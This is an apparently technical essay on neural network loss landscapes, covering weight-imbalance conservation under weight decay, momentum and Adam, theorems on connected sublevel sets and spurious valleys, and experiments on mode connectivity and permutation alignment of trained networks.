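$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -2\lambda c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c(t) = c(0)\,e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

Weight decay shrinks a negative imbalance, but the imbalance remains negative at every finite time. The output weight still can't be zero, since $a^2 \ge |c(0)|\,e^{-2\lambda t}$. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that every conservation law of gradient flow with weight decay comes from a law without it, with the weights multiplied by a factor that undoes the decay. Here the conserved quantity is $e^{2\lambda t}c$.

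The result changes if the decay is unequal. With strength $\lambda_w$ on the incoming weights and $\lambda_a$ on the output weight,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -2\lambda_a c + 2(\lambda_a - \lambda_w)\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

If the output weight decays faster, the last term is positive and can raise the imbalance from negative to positive. A neuron with $w = (1, 2)$ and $a = 3$ has an imbalance of $-4$. If only the output weight decays, at $\lambda_a = 0.1$, and the loss gradient is zero, the imbalance rises to zero in about 2.9 units of time. If the incoming weights decay faster, a harmless neuron can become pathological.

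The common practice of exempting biases from weight decay is a form of unequal decay that helps. A hidden neuron's bias $b$ counts as one of its incoming weights, so the imbalance then obeys $dc/dt = -2\lambda c + 2\lambda b^2$. A nonzero bias therefore pushes the imbalance upwards and can make it positive.

An $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, has the opposite effect. It changes the imbalance at a rate proportional to $|a|$ minus the sum of the absolute incoming weights. When the imbalance is zero, that sum is at least $|a|$, so the penalty can't make a pathological neuron harmless while its weights are nonzero, though it can make a harmless one pathological.

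Equal weight decay still matters in combination with finite steps. For gradient descent, the exact formula becomes

$$c' = (1 - h\lambda)^2\,c + h^2\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_a^2\big).$$

The first term shrinks the original imbalance, while the second keeps adding drift, which is never negative for a pathological neuron in a network with one output. Even a small drift can eventually exceed what remains of the original imbalance. The product $h\lambda$ determines how fast the original imbalance fades. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used in one run, it takes about 50,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. With a weight decay of 0.005, which they also tried, it takes about 1,000.

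### Momentum

Momentum makes each step depend on past gradients as well as the current one. In the limit of small steps, the weights behave like a heavy ball with friction $\gamma$:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \gamma\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

Differentiating the imbalance twice and cancelling the loss gradients as before gives

$$\frac{d^2c}{dt^2} + \gamma\frac{dc}{dt} = 2\left(\left\lVert\frac{dw}{dt}\right\rVert^2 - \left(\frac{da}{dt}\right)^2\right).$$

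So the imbalance changes whenever the incoming and output weights move at different speeds, however small the optimiser's steps are.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) proved in *Keep the Momentum* that a two-layer ReLU network without biases has no conservation law under momentum, even if the law may depend on time and the weights' velocities. For deeper networks and networks with biases, they checked small random examples by computer and found none either. Linear networks do have some conservation laws under momentum, which resemble the conservation of angular momentum. These laws come from rotations of the hidden layer, which give no law under gradient flow. ReLU networks don't have this rotation symmetry, so they have no such laws.

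The imbalance may still change little. In the same paper, the researchers trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons on MNIST. Without momentum, the imbalance they plotted was almost constant except at step sizes close to instability. Stronger momentum made it vary more, but only within a limited range that depended on the momentum's strength. Kunin and colleagues found that for most standard settings, momentum has much the same effect on these quantities as training faster without it.

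Momentum also lets a neuron's weights keep moving after the neuron switches off. Suppose its output weight is $-0.5$ and rising at a rate of 1 when the neuron's gradient vanishes, with friction 1. The weight then rises by 1 and ends at $0.5$. Its sign has changed, but the neuron contributes nothing unless its incoming weights also move to values that switch it back on.

### Adam

Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Because each weight has its own scale, the imbalance is no longer conserved. If all weights of a neuron shared one scale, the imbalance would remain constant in the limit of small steps, because the two parts of the gradient would still cancel. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that if all weights in the network share a single scale, even one that varies over time,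 training follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed.

In 2025, Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam without running averages, which moves every weight at the same speed in the direction that lowers the loss. For one incoming and one output weight, this flow conserves $|w| - |a|$. The start $(1, -2)$ fails again because $w$ reaches zero while $a$ is still $-1$. For larger two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found numerically that no conservation law remains.

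A neuron with two inputs shows how quickly the imbalance can change. It starts with $w = (1, 1)$, $a = 1.5$ and an imbalance of $-0.25$. The table compares one gradient descent step with one Adam step, both with $h = 0.1$, for two values of $D$. The first step of full Adam is practically the same as in the simplified version.

| $D$ | Optimiser | New $w$ | New $a$ | New imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
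| (0.1, −1) | gradient descent | (1.015, 0.85) | 1.41 | −0.235 |
| (0.1, −1) | Adam | (1.1, 0.9) | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| (−1, −1) | gradient descent | (0.85, 0.85) | 1.3 | −0.245 |
| (−1, −1) | Adam | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.4 | −0.34 |

Adam makes the neuron harmless in one case and more pathological in the other. Unlike gradient descent with small steps, it can also create pathological neurons. Reducing the step size $h$ doesn't restore the law, because the change per step is proportional to $h$ and the number of steps needed grows as $h$ shrinks.

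Singh's experiments also suggest that step size doesn't explain why Adam departs from gradient descent. Singh used both optimisers to fit a product of two matrices on four image datasets. As the learning rate fell, the gap between the Adam and gradient descent solutions levelled off at hundreds to thousands of times the gap between two gradient descent runs. Singh also trained transformers that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated query and key matrices. They diverged at the first step under Adam but stayed together under gradient descent.

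A trapped initialisation can stay trapped even without the conservation law. In the two-neuron experiment of Nurisso and colleagues, the target is $-(x_1 + x_2)$ on the unit square and both output weights start positive. The network's output is too high everywhere, so under the simplified Adam flow all weights of an active neuron fall at the same speed. In a pathological neuron, each incoming weight is smaller than the output weight, so both incoming weights become negative and the neuron switches off on the whole square before its output weight reaches zero.

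For this task, the simplified flow even makes the condition for success stricter, because a single incoming weight must exceed the output weight, whereas under gradient flow the length of the whole incoming weight vector must exceed it. A neuron with $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $a = 0.6$ has a positive imbalance but still fails under the simplified flow.

### How firmly do the theorems bind a real run?

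The barriers hold quite firmly for full-batch gradient descent with small steps. In the two-neuron experiment, the trapped start stayed trapped at a step size of $h = 0.01$. Jumping the barrier would have required a mean squared error above 3,750, but the range of the starting weights limits the error to 100. The imbalances drifted by less than one percent. If drift grows in proportion to the step size, $h$ would have to be about 1 or more for drift to cancel an imbalance completely.

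Under SGD with a high learning rate and weight decay, the barrier is better treated as temporary. The original imbalance fades over thousands of steps, and drift can then make it positive. This can help only if the neuron is still active on some training examples by then. With momentum or Adam, the imbalance doesn't guarantee that an initialisation is trapped or that it can escape. If gradient flow would trap an initialisation, we have to train from it to find out whether these optimisers trap it too.

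A direct test would train networks from initialisations known to be trapped, using SGD, momentum and Adam at several learning rates, and record how many reach the global minimum. It should also record which neurons switch off, since a dead neuron and a fixed sign can produce the same final loss. I have found no published test of this kind.

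## When does theory guarantee that the minima are connected?

Whether an optimiser escapes from a trapped start depends on the steps it takes. A separate group of theorems covers only which paths exist on the loss surface, regardless of the optimiser. In a wide enough network, every weight setting has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises, including starts that gradient flow can't escape.

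### Two kinds of guarantee

The sublevel set at height $\alpha$ contains all weight settings whose loss is at most $\alpha$. If every sublevel set is connected, we can get from any weight setting to any other without exceeding the higher of their two losses. The global minima then form a connected set, because they are the sublevel set at the lowest height.

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, study a weaker property, the absence of spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected component of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum. A loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every weight setting has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. The function $(z^2-1)^2$ has no spurious valleys, although its sublevel sets below height 1 each have two pieces.

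Neither property rules out flat spurious minima. The one-neuron ReLU network $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$, trained on a single example with input 1 and desired output 1, has such a minimum at $w = -1$, $a = 1$. From there we can lower $a$ to 0, raise $w$ to 1 and then raise $a$ back to 1. The loss stays at 1 during the first two moves and falls to 0 during the third, so this minimum doesn't lie in a spurious valley.

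Freeman and Bruna (2016) prove in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* that if all sublevel sets are connected, every strict local minimum is global. A minimum is strict if all nearby settings have a higher loss. This result holds trivially for ReLU networks without weight decay, because they have no strict minima. We can always rescale a neuron, or change the weights on one side of it if those on the other side are zero, without affecting the loss.

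### One spare neuron

Suppose the target is $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$, with inputs spread over the whole plane, and the network has two hidden ReLU neurons. The target's graph has a crease along each axis, and each neuron can produce only one crease, so at a global minimum one neuron's incoming weights are a positive multiple of $(1, 0)$ and the other's are a positive multiple of $(0, 1)$. Swapping the neurons along a continuous path would turn their creases away from the axes and raise the loss, so the two permuted copies of the solution lie in separate components.

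Freeman and Bruna give an example with a lower bound on the loss barrier between two copies of a solution. The data form two clusters, and a two-neuron network has two solutions that differ only by an exchange of the neurons. If the clusters are tight, both solutions have a loss close to zero. Exchanging the neurons flips the sign of the determinant of the incoming weight matrix, so every path between the solutions passes through a point where the determinant is zero and the loss is at least 1/2.

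Adding a third neuron removes the barrier. The table shows, for the target above, how to exchange neurons 1 and 2. Each cell lists a neuron's incoming weights, then its output weight.

| Move | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0); 1 | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 1); 0 |
| Turn neuron 3 | (1, 0); 1 | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 0 |
| Shift output weight from 1 to 3 | (1, 0); 0 | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 1 |
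| Turn neuron 1 | (0, 1); 0 | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 1 |
| Shift output weight from 2 to 1 | (0, 1); −1 | (0, 1); 0 | (1, 0); 1 |
| Turn neuron 2 | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 0 | (1, 0); 1 |
| Shift output weight from 3 to 2 | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 1 | (1, 0); 0 |
| Turn neuron 3 back | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 1 | (1, 1); 0 |

The network computes the target throughout. Turning a neuron doesn't change the network's output because the neuron's output weight is zero at the time. Shifting output weight between two neurons doesn't change it either, because they have the same incoming weights, so only the sum of their output weights matters. Both steps work for any activation function.

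Şimşek and colleagues use these moves to prove that one extra neuron joins all permuted minima of a two-layer network. Any reordering can be done by swapping two neurons at a time, so repeating the moves reaches every copy. They also count the flat pieces that make up the connected set, and find 12 for two necessary neurons and one spare. In six of these, one neuron has zero output weight and free incoming weights. In the other six, two neurons share the same incoming weights. The path in the table alternates between the two kinds. With four necessary neurons and one spare, there are 360 pieces. In deeper networks, one extra neuron in every hidden layer is enough to connect the permuted minima.

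The result assumes that the solution at minimal width is unique up to permutation. A finite training set can violate this assumption, since different functions may fit it equally well. With a spare neuron, each solution is still connected to its permuted copies, but two different solutions may remain disconnected. Şimşek and colleagues cite an earlier construction of a finite dataset on which an overparameterised ReLU network has disconnected global minima.

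### Optima under weight decay

Weight decay penalises some of these moves. A neuron with output weight zero can no longer have arbitrary incoming weights, because they add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the decay is equal on both layers, every neuron at an optimum has $\lVert w\rVert = |a|$, since rescaling would otherwise lower the penalty. All weights of an unused neuron must therefore be zero.

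We can still move a neuron with weights $(w, a)$ into an unused place by splitting it:

$$(\cos\varphi\; w,\ \cos\varphi\; a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\sin\varphi\; w,\ \sin\varphi\; a).$$

As $\varphi$ goes from 0° to 90°, the second neuron gradually takes over from the first. Since $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$, neither the network's output nor the sum of its squared weights changes. Two neurons can be swapped in three such transfers, using a spare neuron.

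Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, worked out how the set of optima changes with width for two-layer ReLU networks with one output. They assume equal weight decay on both layers and a loss that is strictly convex in the network's outputs. They call the result a staircase of connectivity. It has two critical widths:

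- $m^*$ is the smallest number of neurons with which the network can reach the lowest regularised loss possible at any width.
- $M^*$ is the largest number of neurons in an optimum without redundancy, where no neuron's outputs on the training data are a combination of the others'.

| Width, for $N$ training examples | Set of optima |
|---|---|
| $m^*$ | finitely many separate points |
| $m^* + 1$ or more | some optima are joined by a path |
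| $M^*$ | disconnected, with at least one isolated point |
| $M^* + 1$ or more | every optimum is connected to its permuted copies |
| $\min(m^* + M^*,\, N + 1)$ or more | connected |

The proof rewrites training as a convex problem. Each neuron is on for some training examples and off for the others. For each such pattern and each sign of the output weight, the optimal incoming weights can point in only one direction. Only how strongly the network uses each direction can vary, and the optimal combinations of strengths form a convex polytope, which is connected. A network with $m$ neurons can directly represent only those points of the polytope that use at most $m$ directions, and these may lie in separate pieces.

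Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples, whose inputs are $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ and whose desired outputs are both 1. The neurons have biases, and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. At every optimum the network outputs 0.95 on both examples, but it can do so in different ways:

- One neuron with only a bias gives the constant function 0.95.
- Two neurons that slope in opposite directions give 0.475 in the middle and rise to 0.95 at the training inputs.
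- Three neurons can mix these two functions in any proportion.

Here the polytope is a line segment, with the constant function at one end and the sloping pair at the other. A network with one neuron has a single optimum. With two neurons, it can represent only the ends of the segment. Splitting the constant neuron gives a continuous curve of optima, while the sloping pair and its permuted copy are isolated points, so the set of optima has three components. With three neurons, the network can represent the whole segment, and a path with a constant loss of 0.0975 connects the two functions.

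Kim and colleagues suspect that datasets with several truly different optima are rare. If the optimum is unique apart from exchanging and splitting neurons, $m^*$ and $M^*$ are equal and one spare neuron is enough to connect all the minima, as in the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues.

### As many neurons as training examples

Stronger guarantees need a width that grows with the amount of data. Venturi and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with at least $N$ hidden neurons has no spurious valleys on $N$ training examples, for any continuous activation function and any convex loss.

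To see why, we can list each neuron's outputs on the $N$ examples as a vector. The network's outputs are a linear combination of these vectors, with the output weights as coefficients. If the vectors span everything that neurons of this kind can produce on the data, we can keep the incoming weights fixed and move the output weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises along this line.

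If the $N$ vectors don't span the space, at least one of them is a linear combination of the others. We can transfer that neuron's output weight to the other neurons without changing the network's outputs on the data. The neuron then no longer affects the outputs, so we can vary its incoming weights until its vector is not a linear combination of the others. Repeating this eventually gives a set of neurons for which the straight line works.

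Connecting all sublevel sets takes slightly more neurons. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved that $2N$ neurons in the first hidden layer are enough, under further conditions on the network. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered this to $N + 1$. With $N + 1$ neurons, at least one is always redundant on the data, even when the others produce $N$ independent vectors. We can use this neuron to turn the first layer into that of any other network, one neuron at a time, without changing the loss. Once the first layers match, a straight line between the output weights completes the path for two-layer networks.

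In a deeper network, the remaining layers receive the first layer's outputs as if they were new training data. Nguyen's earlier theorem proves that the sublevel sets of such a network are connected if the data vectors are linearly independent, every later layer is narrower than the one before, and the activation is strictly monotonic and takes all real values. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero, meets the condition on the activation. Plain ReLU doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The two-layer argument doesn't need this condition and also works for plain ReLU with biases.

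With only $N$ neurons, the global minima can be disconnected. Suppose there are two training examples with desired outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and two hidden neurons. The $2\times2$ matrix of hidden outputs must be invertible at every perfect fit, because the desired outputs are linearly independent. Swapping the neurons flips the sign of its determinant, so any continuous path from a perfect fit to its swapped copy must pass through a determinant of zero, where the fit is not perfect.

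Nguyen's general version of this argument applies only when the network has at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. In a network with one output, $N$ neurons can still be too few, for a different reason. A single leaky ReLU neuron can fit one example with input 1 and desired output 1 with either two positive weights or two negative ones. These solutions form separate branches, as in the linear network.

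A threshold of $N+1$ is far above the width of most practical networks. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it requires 60,001 neurons in the first hidden layer. The proofs also work for any desired outputs, including random ones, because $N$ suitable neurons can fit any outputs on $N$ points. Venturi and colleagues warn that this kind of argument does not use the structure of the data, which would matter for the loss on new examples.

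### Fewer neurons than examples

At smaller widths, no guarantee holds for all data. Venturi and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with at least two inputs and any fixed width, some data distribution creates spurious valleys. The distribution can be chosen so that leaving a valley requires raising the loss by any given amount. The valleys also have positive volume, so a random start from a distribution that covers parameter space has a positive probability of landing in one.

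We can still get approximate guarantees. Freeman and Bruna consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, $d$ inputs and one output, and measure the expected loss over the data distribution. They limit the length of each incoming weight vector and penalise the absolute values of the output weights. They prove that any two weight settings with loss at most $\lambda$ have a path between them on which the loss never exceeds the larger of $\lambda$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. As $m$ grows, $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/d}$, up to a constant factor.

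The proof relies on the fact that many vectors in a space of fixed dimension can't all point in very different directions. In a wide layer, some neurons therefore have almost parallel incoming weights, and merging them raises the loss only slightly. This frees neurons that can be used to build part of the other network. However, the bound shrinks slowly with width when there are many inputs. With $d$ inputs, halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as many neurons, which is 4 times for two inputs and 1,024 times for ten.

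Venturi and colleagues prove a different approximate guarantee, for random starts instead of all starts. If the incoming weights and biases are random points on a sphere, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ a path of non-increasing loss leads to within $\lambda$ of the lowest squared error that any function could achieve. The required width is of order $\tfrac1\lambda\log\tfrac{1}{\lambda\delta}$. So spurious valleys may exist, but a wide network usually starts outside those whose lowest loss is high.

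The path in this proof keeps the incoming weights fixed and changes only the output weights. Training only the output weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent can follow such a path. The imbalance barrier doesn't block it either, because the imbalance is conserved only when both layers follow the gradient. But the researchers note that training only the output layer generally performs worse than training both layers, which may need fewer neurons.

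### What splitting a neuron does to the loss surface

Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, study how extra neurons create new symmetries and what these do to the curvature of the loss. We can split a neuron into two in different ways without changing the function:

- Copy the incoming weights and divide the output weight between the copies. This works for any activation.
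- Divide the incoming weights between the copies in positive proportions and keep the full output weight in both. This works for ReLU because a positive factor passes through it.

Both operations can make a minimum easier or harder to approach. For example, the neuron with $w = 0.5$ and $a = 2$ fits an example whose input and desired output are both 1. Under half the squared error, the curvature of the loss across the set of minima is $w^2 + a^2 = 4.25$. If we divide the output weight equally between two copies, each has $w = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, and the curvature falls to 2.5. For a neuron with $w = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, the same split raises the curvature from 4.25 to about 8.1. Sareen and colleagues show that splitting in general acts like giving each weight its own scale. Suitable scales can make the curvature more even across directions, which helps gradient descent, but no choice of scales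 is guaranteed to help.

They also prove that the probability of starting within a given distance of a global minimum grows with width once the network is wide enough, but they don't prove that training finds that minimum. In experiments with fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, wider networks had lower maximum curvature and converged faster.

Splitting also changes the imbalances. A neuron with $w = (1, 2)$ and $a = 3$ has an imbalance of $-4$. If we divide its output weight equally between two copies, each copy has $a = 1.5$ and an imbalance of $5 - 2.25 = 2.75$, so its output weight can now change sign. If we divide the incoming weights instead, each copy has an imbalance of $1.25 - 9 = -7.75$. Two wider networks can therefore start with the same function even though only one of them has the barrier.

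### Why trapped starts don't contradict the theorems

In the two-neuron experiment of Nurisso and colleagues, the target is $-(x_1 + x_2)$ on the unit square, and the trapped initialisation has positive output weights and imbalances of $-0.1$. From there, gradient flow lowers the incoming weights of each active neuron until the neuron is inactive on all the data, which leaves a loss of about 1.17.

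Suppose the first neuron ends with incoming weights $(-0.3, -0.1)$ and output weight $0.45$. Two moves lead from there to a global minimum:

1. Lower the output weight from $0.45$ to $-1$. The neuron is off on the whole square, so the loss doesn't change.
2. Move the incoming weights in a straight line to $(1, 1)$. Both weights increase all the way, so the output falls from 0 towards $-(x_1 + x_2)$ at every point without overshooting, and the loss never rises.

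Adding these moves to the end of the gradient-flow run gives a path of non-increasing loss from the trapped start to zero loss. So the start doesn't lie in a spurious valley, even though two neurons are far fewer than the 8,000 training examples. But gradient flow can't make the first move, because an inactive neuron has zero gradient.

The first move also changes the imbalance, which gradient flow would conserve. It has risen from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ by the time the output weight passes through zero. The proofs for networks without weight decay repeatedly make a neuron idle in the same way, by setting its output weight to zero. A neuron's imbalance can't be negative at that point, so a pathological neuron under gradient flow can never follow such a path, however wide the network is. With weight decay, the corresponding path passes through a point where all of the neuron's weights are zero, which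 gradient flow can't reach in finite time from a nonzero neuron.

So both results can hold for the same network. With 8,001 hidden neurons and biases, all sublevel sets are connected for the 8,000 training examples. But if every neuron starts pathological with a positive output weight, the network's output can never become negative, and the loss stays at or above about 1.17. Connected minima don't rule out such a start, though random signs make it extremely unlikely.

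Nguyen's 2019 paper states that connected sublevel sets don't ensure that gradient descent converges to a global minimum from an arbitrary initialisation. Venturi and colleagues likewise write that their results don't show how gradient descent performs when there are no spurious valleys.

In Kim and colleagues' example with two training points, three neurons are enough to connect every sublevel set, but some gradient descent runs with three neurons still got stuck at a local minimum. Fewer runs got stuck with five neurons. Runs can fail this way when the output weights can't change sign. If all output weights start negative and all neurons are pathological, equal weight decay keeps those weights negative under gradient flow. The network's output then can't rise above zero, so its loss can't fall below 1, while the optimum has a loss of 0.0975.

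## What do experiments say about how trained networks are connected?

The theorems on connected sublevel sets require far more neurons than most practical networks have. Researchers study how networks of ordinary size are connected by training two from different random starts and searching for a path of low loss between their trained weights. If such a path exists, the networks have mode connectivity (a "mode" is a trained solution).

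### Curved paths between trained networks

The simplest path is a straight line. The loss barrier between two networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B)\Big].$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Most experiments compute the barrier from the loss on test data.

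The loss barrier on the straight line between independently trained networks is usually high, but a curve can often avoid it. *Topological Obstructions in Neural Networks’ Learning* (Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues, 2020) credits Garipov and colleagues (2018) and Draxler and colleagues (2018) with first finding curves on which training and test loss stay surprisingly flat. A common way to find such a path is to connect the two networks with two straight segments that meet at a bend. Gradient descent then moves the bend to lower the loss at randomly chosen points on the path, while the endpoints stay fixed.

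The one-neuron ReLU network shows why bending the path helps. For input 1 and target output 1, two of its global minima $(w, a)$ are $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, at $(1.25, 1.25)$, the network outputs about 1.56, and the loss (half the squared error) is 0.158. If the path instead consists of two straight segments that meet at $(1, 1)$, the loss never exceeds 0.008.

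Both minima lie on the same curve of global minima, so a barrier on the straight line between two minima doesn't show whether they are in separate components. A low-loss curve between them is better evidence, but it shows only that the two networks lie in the same component of the sublevel set at the curve's highest loss. The global minima themselves could still form several pieces separated by low ridges.

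### Matching the neurons of two networks

A straight line can also fail because two networks have learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Here are two networks that both roughly compute $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$:

| Network | $w_1$ | $a_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.1) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.1 | (1.1, 0) | 0.9 |
| Average of A and B | (0.55, 0.5) | −0.05 | (0.55, 0.5) | −0.05 |
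| Average after exchanging B's neurons | (1.05, 0.05) | 0.95 | (0.05, 0.95) | −1.05 |

The plain average of the two networks outputs almost nothing. If we first reorder B's neurons, which doesn't change what B computes, the average is as good as either network.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that permutation symmetry explains the barriers in general. If they are right, we can permute most solutions found by SGD so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) tested the conjecture with three ways of choosing the permutation.

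Weight matching reorders B's neurons to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights. In the example, the sum is $-1.81$ in the original order and $4$ after the exchange. For a single hidden layer, this is a standard assignment problem, which a computer can solve quickly without trying all orders. With more hidden layers, the choices interact, because reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is then NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves on to another layer, and repeats until no layer's order changes. It usually takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

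Activation matching pairs the neurons that respond most similarly to the training data, and it can treat each layer separately. Adnan and colleagues used it to reorder their masks. The third method starts from the result of weight matching and uses gradient descent to search for the permutation that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint of the line. This makes it the most accurate of the three but by far the slowest.

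### Where matching works and where it fails

On MNIST, all three methods reduced the barrier to zero for fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found that barriers remained between networks of standard width even after matching, but shrank as the networks grew wider. The barrier reached zero for a ResNet-20 with 32 times the standard width, the first such result for independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

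The failures in narrow networks could mean either that the methods miss a suitable permutation or that none exists. Researchers can't find out which by trying every permutation, because even a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about $10^{3498}$ of them. For this reason, Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

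They also couldn't find linear connectivity early in training, and it emerged only gradually. But they cite concurrent work by Benzing and colleagues, who connected two networks at initialisation using the permutation that matched them at the end of training. This suggests that the random initialisation at least partly determines which permuted copy of a solution training will approach.

### Very wide networks connect without matching

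Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks don't need a permutation. Many researchers had assumed that width helped because wider networks have more permutations. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the midpoint network lost compared with the average of the two original networks.

| Network | Width multiplier | Dataset | Loss of accuracy, unmatched | Loss of accuracy, after weight matching |
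|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16 | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | 16 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied too much between runs to show that matching does harm, but it clearly wasn't necessary. Random permutations didn't hurt accuracy either.

Suppose, for example, that network A uses only its first neuron, network B uses only its second, and all other weights are zero. Averaging the two networks halves each neuron's incoming and output weights, so each neuron contributes a quarter of what it did before. The averaged network therefore computes $(f_A + f_B)/4$, which is half the average of the two networks' outputs. Scaling all outputs by the same factor doesn't change which class has the highest score. Ito and colleagues measured the outputs of real networks layer by layer and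 found that they came closer to this pattern as width increased. They think this happens because wide networks trained with weight decay have low-rank weight matrices, so each network uses only a few of the available directions. With weaker weight decay, both the pattern and the connectivity broke down.

However, the smaller outputs raise the loss even though they don't affect accuracy. Ito and colleagues obtained a loss barrier near zero only after multiplying the outputs by a factor they estimated from part of the test data. We could get the same effect by scaling the last layer's weights, so the rescaled networks form a low-loss path in parameter space, though not a straight one.

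### Transformers need more than permutations

Transformers have symmetries that mix neurons as well as exchanging them. Each layer reads from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, and adds its output to it. If each layer first divides this list by its overall size (RMSNorm), we can rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the network's output. Permutations are a special case of these rotations.

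*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used this freedom to align small vision transformers and a small version of the language model GPT-2, all with six layers. Weight matching gave an initial rotation and an order for the neurons and attention heads. Gradient descent then adjusted all of these to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. The table shows the loss barriers.

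| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learning barely changed the permutations that weight matching had found. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

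Theus and colleagues measured the zeros on networks they had rewritten so that they could use the rotations. The rewritten network represents each attention head by the product of its query and key matrices. The average of two such products can have twice the rank that the original head allows, so a straight line in the rewritten network need not correspond to any path in the original one.

Straight-line barriers have persisted in later work on language models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets. After the same kind of alignment, the barriers on straight lines ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trainable bend to the path reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06.

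Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, varied how much of the transformer differed between the two networks. They reset part of a trained model to random weights, retrained only that part from different seeds, and aligned the resulting networks. To align two attention layers, they paired up the heads, then looked for the transformation of each head's matrices that brought it closest to its partner. When they retrained only the first attention layer of six-layer models, the full method left about 7 to 12% of the original barrier, while pairing the heads alone left 41 to 96%.

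Tran and colleagues reliably found straight low-loss paths between trained networks when they retrained the first attention layer or all attention layers. When they retrained the entire model, they found such paths only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), despite trying many head permutations and random seeds. They add that this doesn't prove that none exist, because nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer or a way to certify that an alignment is the best possible.

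The available symmetries also depend on the model's design. With rotary position encodings, the symmetries of an attention head can only rotate and scale pairs of query and key coordinates. A head of dimension 64 then has 64 free directions instead of 4,096, which leaves fewer ways to align two networks without changing what they compute.

In experiments on language models far smaller than current commercial ones, researchers have found low-loss curves between trained networks but not low-loss straight lines.

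### Removing the symmetries from the architecture

Matching can show that symmetries contribute to a barrier, but a failed match is hard to interpret. Lim and Putterman (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tested the role of symmetries more directly by changing the architecture so that it had fewer of them. They developed two ways to do this and found linear mode connectivity between the resulting networks without aligning them.

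One such change would be to fix one incoming weight of every neuron, using a different value for each neuron, and train only the rest. Exchanging two neurons would then give weights that the architecture doesn't allow, so a given neuron would be more likely to play the same role in two training runs.

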